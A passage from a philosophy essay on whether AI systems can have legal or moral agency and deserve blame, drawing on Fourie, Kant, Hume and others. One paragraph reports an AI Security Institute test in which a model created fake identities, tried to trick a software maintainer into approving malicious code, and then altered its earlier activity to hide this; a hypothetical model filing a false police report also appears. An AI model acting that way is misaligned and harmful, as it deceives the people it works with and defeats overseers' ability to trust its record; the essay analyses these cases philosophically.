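Fourie mainly argues that an AI system could have legal agency without moral agency. He distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create them through one's own actions. A newborn baby can own a house but can't sell it, because selling requires legal agency. Fourie thinks lawmakers might consider giving legal agency to some AI systems whose behaviour nobody can adequately trace to a particular human decision. Such a system would be liable in addition to its developers.

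Fourie separates the legal question from the moral one, which people often run together, but does not tell lawmakers when to give a system legal powers and duties. The separation rests on Kant's idea that law concerns outward conduct and morality concerns inner motives. Criminal law fits this idea badly, since it distinguishes murder from an accident by what the killer intended. A system that could only sign contracts might need few of a moral agent's capacities, while one that could commit crimes would need more. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose which powers and duties to confer before they knew which capacities to look for.

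### Judging without a theory

People blamed one another, accepted excuses and made allowances for small children long before anyone had a theory of agency. They made terrible mistakes, but they often judged well. If they didn't need a theory, perhaps we don't need one for AI.

A skill can depend on local conditions without the skilled person knowing it. Someone who has gathered mushrooms all her life in Southeast Asia may judge them expertly there. In North America, she may pick a death cap, because a young one looks much like the edible paddy straw mushroom. She is as skilled as before, but the appearance she could rely on at home is bad evidence in North America that a mushroom is edible.

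We similarly judge one another by signs that go together in people. Fourie describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reported by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If a person had done this, we would be confident that they knew it was wrong, because people usually hide evidence out of fear or shame. A model might do the same because hiding the evidence helps it finish the task, or because it has learned from many stories in which people hide evidence. Its behaviour is still alarming, but it is weaker evidence of a guilty mind than the same behaviour would be in a person.

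Ordinary people's judgments about AI can also change with how a case is described. In the bank robbery studies, they changed when the story divided the AI into two programs. People with reliable intuitions about such cases would presumably not be so easily swayed.

None of this shows that we need a complete theory. The mushroom picker needs to learn that death caps grow in North America and leave white spores, whereas paddy straw mushrooms leave pink ones, but she does not have to become a biologist. Similarly, we can ask whether a model also hides harmless mistakes, or whether it stops hiding things when hiding no longer helps with the task. People have corrected their practices this way before. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise sentenced a pig to death for killing a child, and Europeans eventually gave up such trials without first agreeing on what an agent is.

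Our existing skill at judging people's excuses still works for much of what we need to judge, because people build and run AI systems. Their excuses are familiar: they did not know, they had no time, or someone else was supposed to check.

### From a description to desert

Suppose researchers did finish a complete descriptive theory of agency and applied it to a language model. They could still not infer from the theory alone that the model deserved blame. The general point, that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, goes back to David Hume. Consider this argument about an imaginary model:

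1. The model sent the police a false report, knew what harm such reports do, and could have refrained.
2. Anything that knowingly risks such harm when it could refrain, and has no good reason to take the risk, deserves blame.
3. The model had no good reason to take the risk.
4. Therefore, the model deserves blame.

A descriptive theory might establish premise 1, but not premise 2. Pereboom accepts that many murderers know what they are doing, but he denies that they deserve blame. He may be wrong, but he doesn't contradict himself, as he would if knowing what they were doing entailed that they deserved blame. Premise 3 is partly normative too, since it includes the claim that none of the model's reasons was good enough.

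Some descriptions may entail moral conclusions. If an act is cruel, for example, there is something bad about it. Likewise, if "agent" means something that can rightly be called to account, then calling a model an agent implies that it can rightly be called to account. But the definition then contains the normative premise, and whoever applies the word to a model has to defend that premise. Champagne might reply that responsibility is an objective fact, but even if premise 2 is objectively true, nobody could discover that by examining the model.

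Every judgment of responsibility therefore needs a premise about which capacities and behavior, in which circumstances, make something a fitting target of a given response. The capacities needed depend on the response, since punishment for its own sake may require more than a demand for reasons does.

Further study of a model would not settle a disagreement like the one between Semler and Himma about whether feeling matters. They would have to argue about why feeling should matter, for example by considering whether a person who could feel neither pain nor shame would still deserve blame for a cruel joke.

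Researchers also need the normative premise to know what to look for. Without it, they would have no reason to study a model's grasp of harm more closely than its grasp of French grammar. In this respect, the descriptive work depends on the normative work. But the premise yields no verdict until someone finds out whether the model has the capacities it lists, and the names of these capacities can be unclear. If the premise requires the model to know what harm a false report does, we have to decide whether a model knows this when it can list the consequences but gives them no weight in choosing what to do. Deciding this requires some theory of knowledge and action, but not a complete theory of agency.
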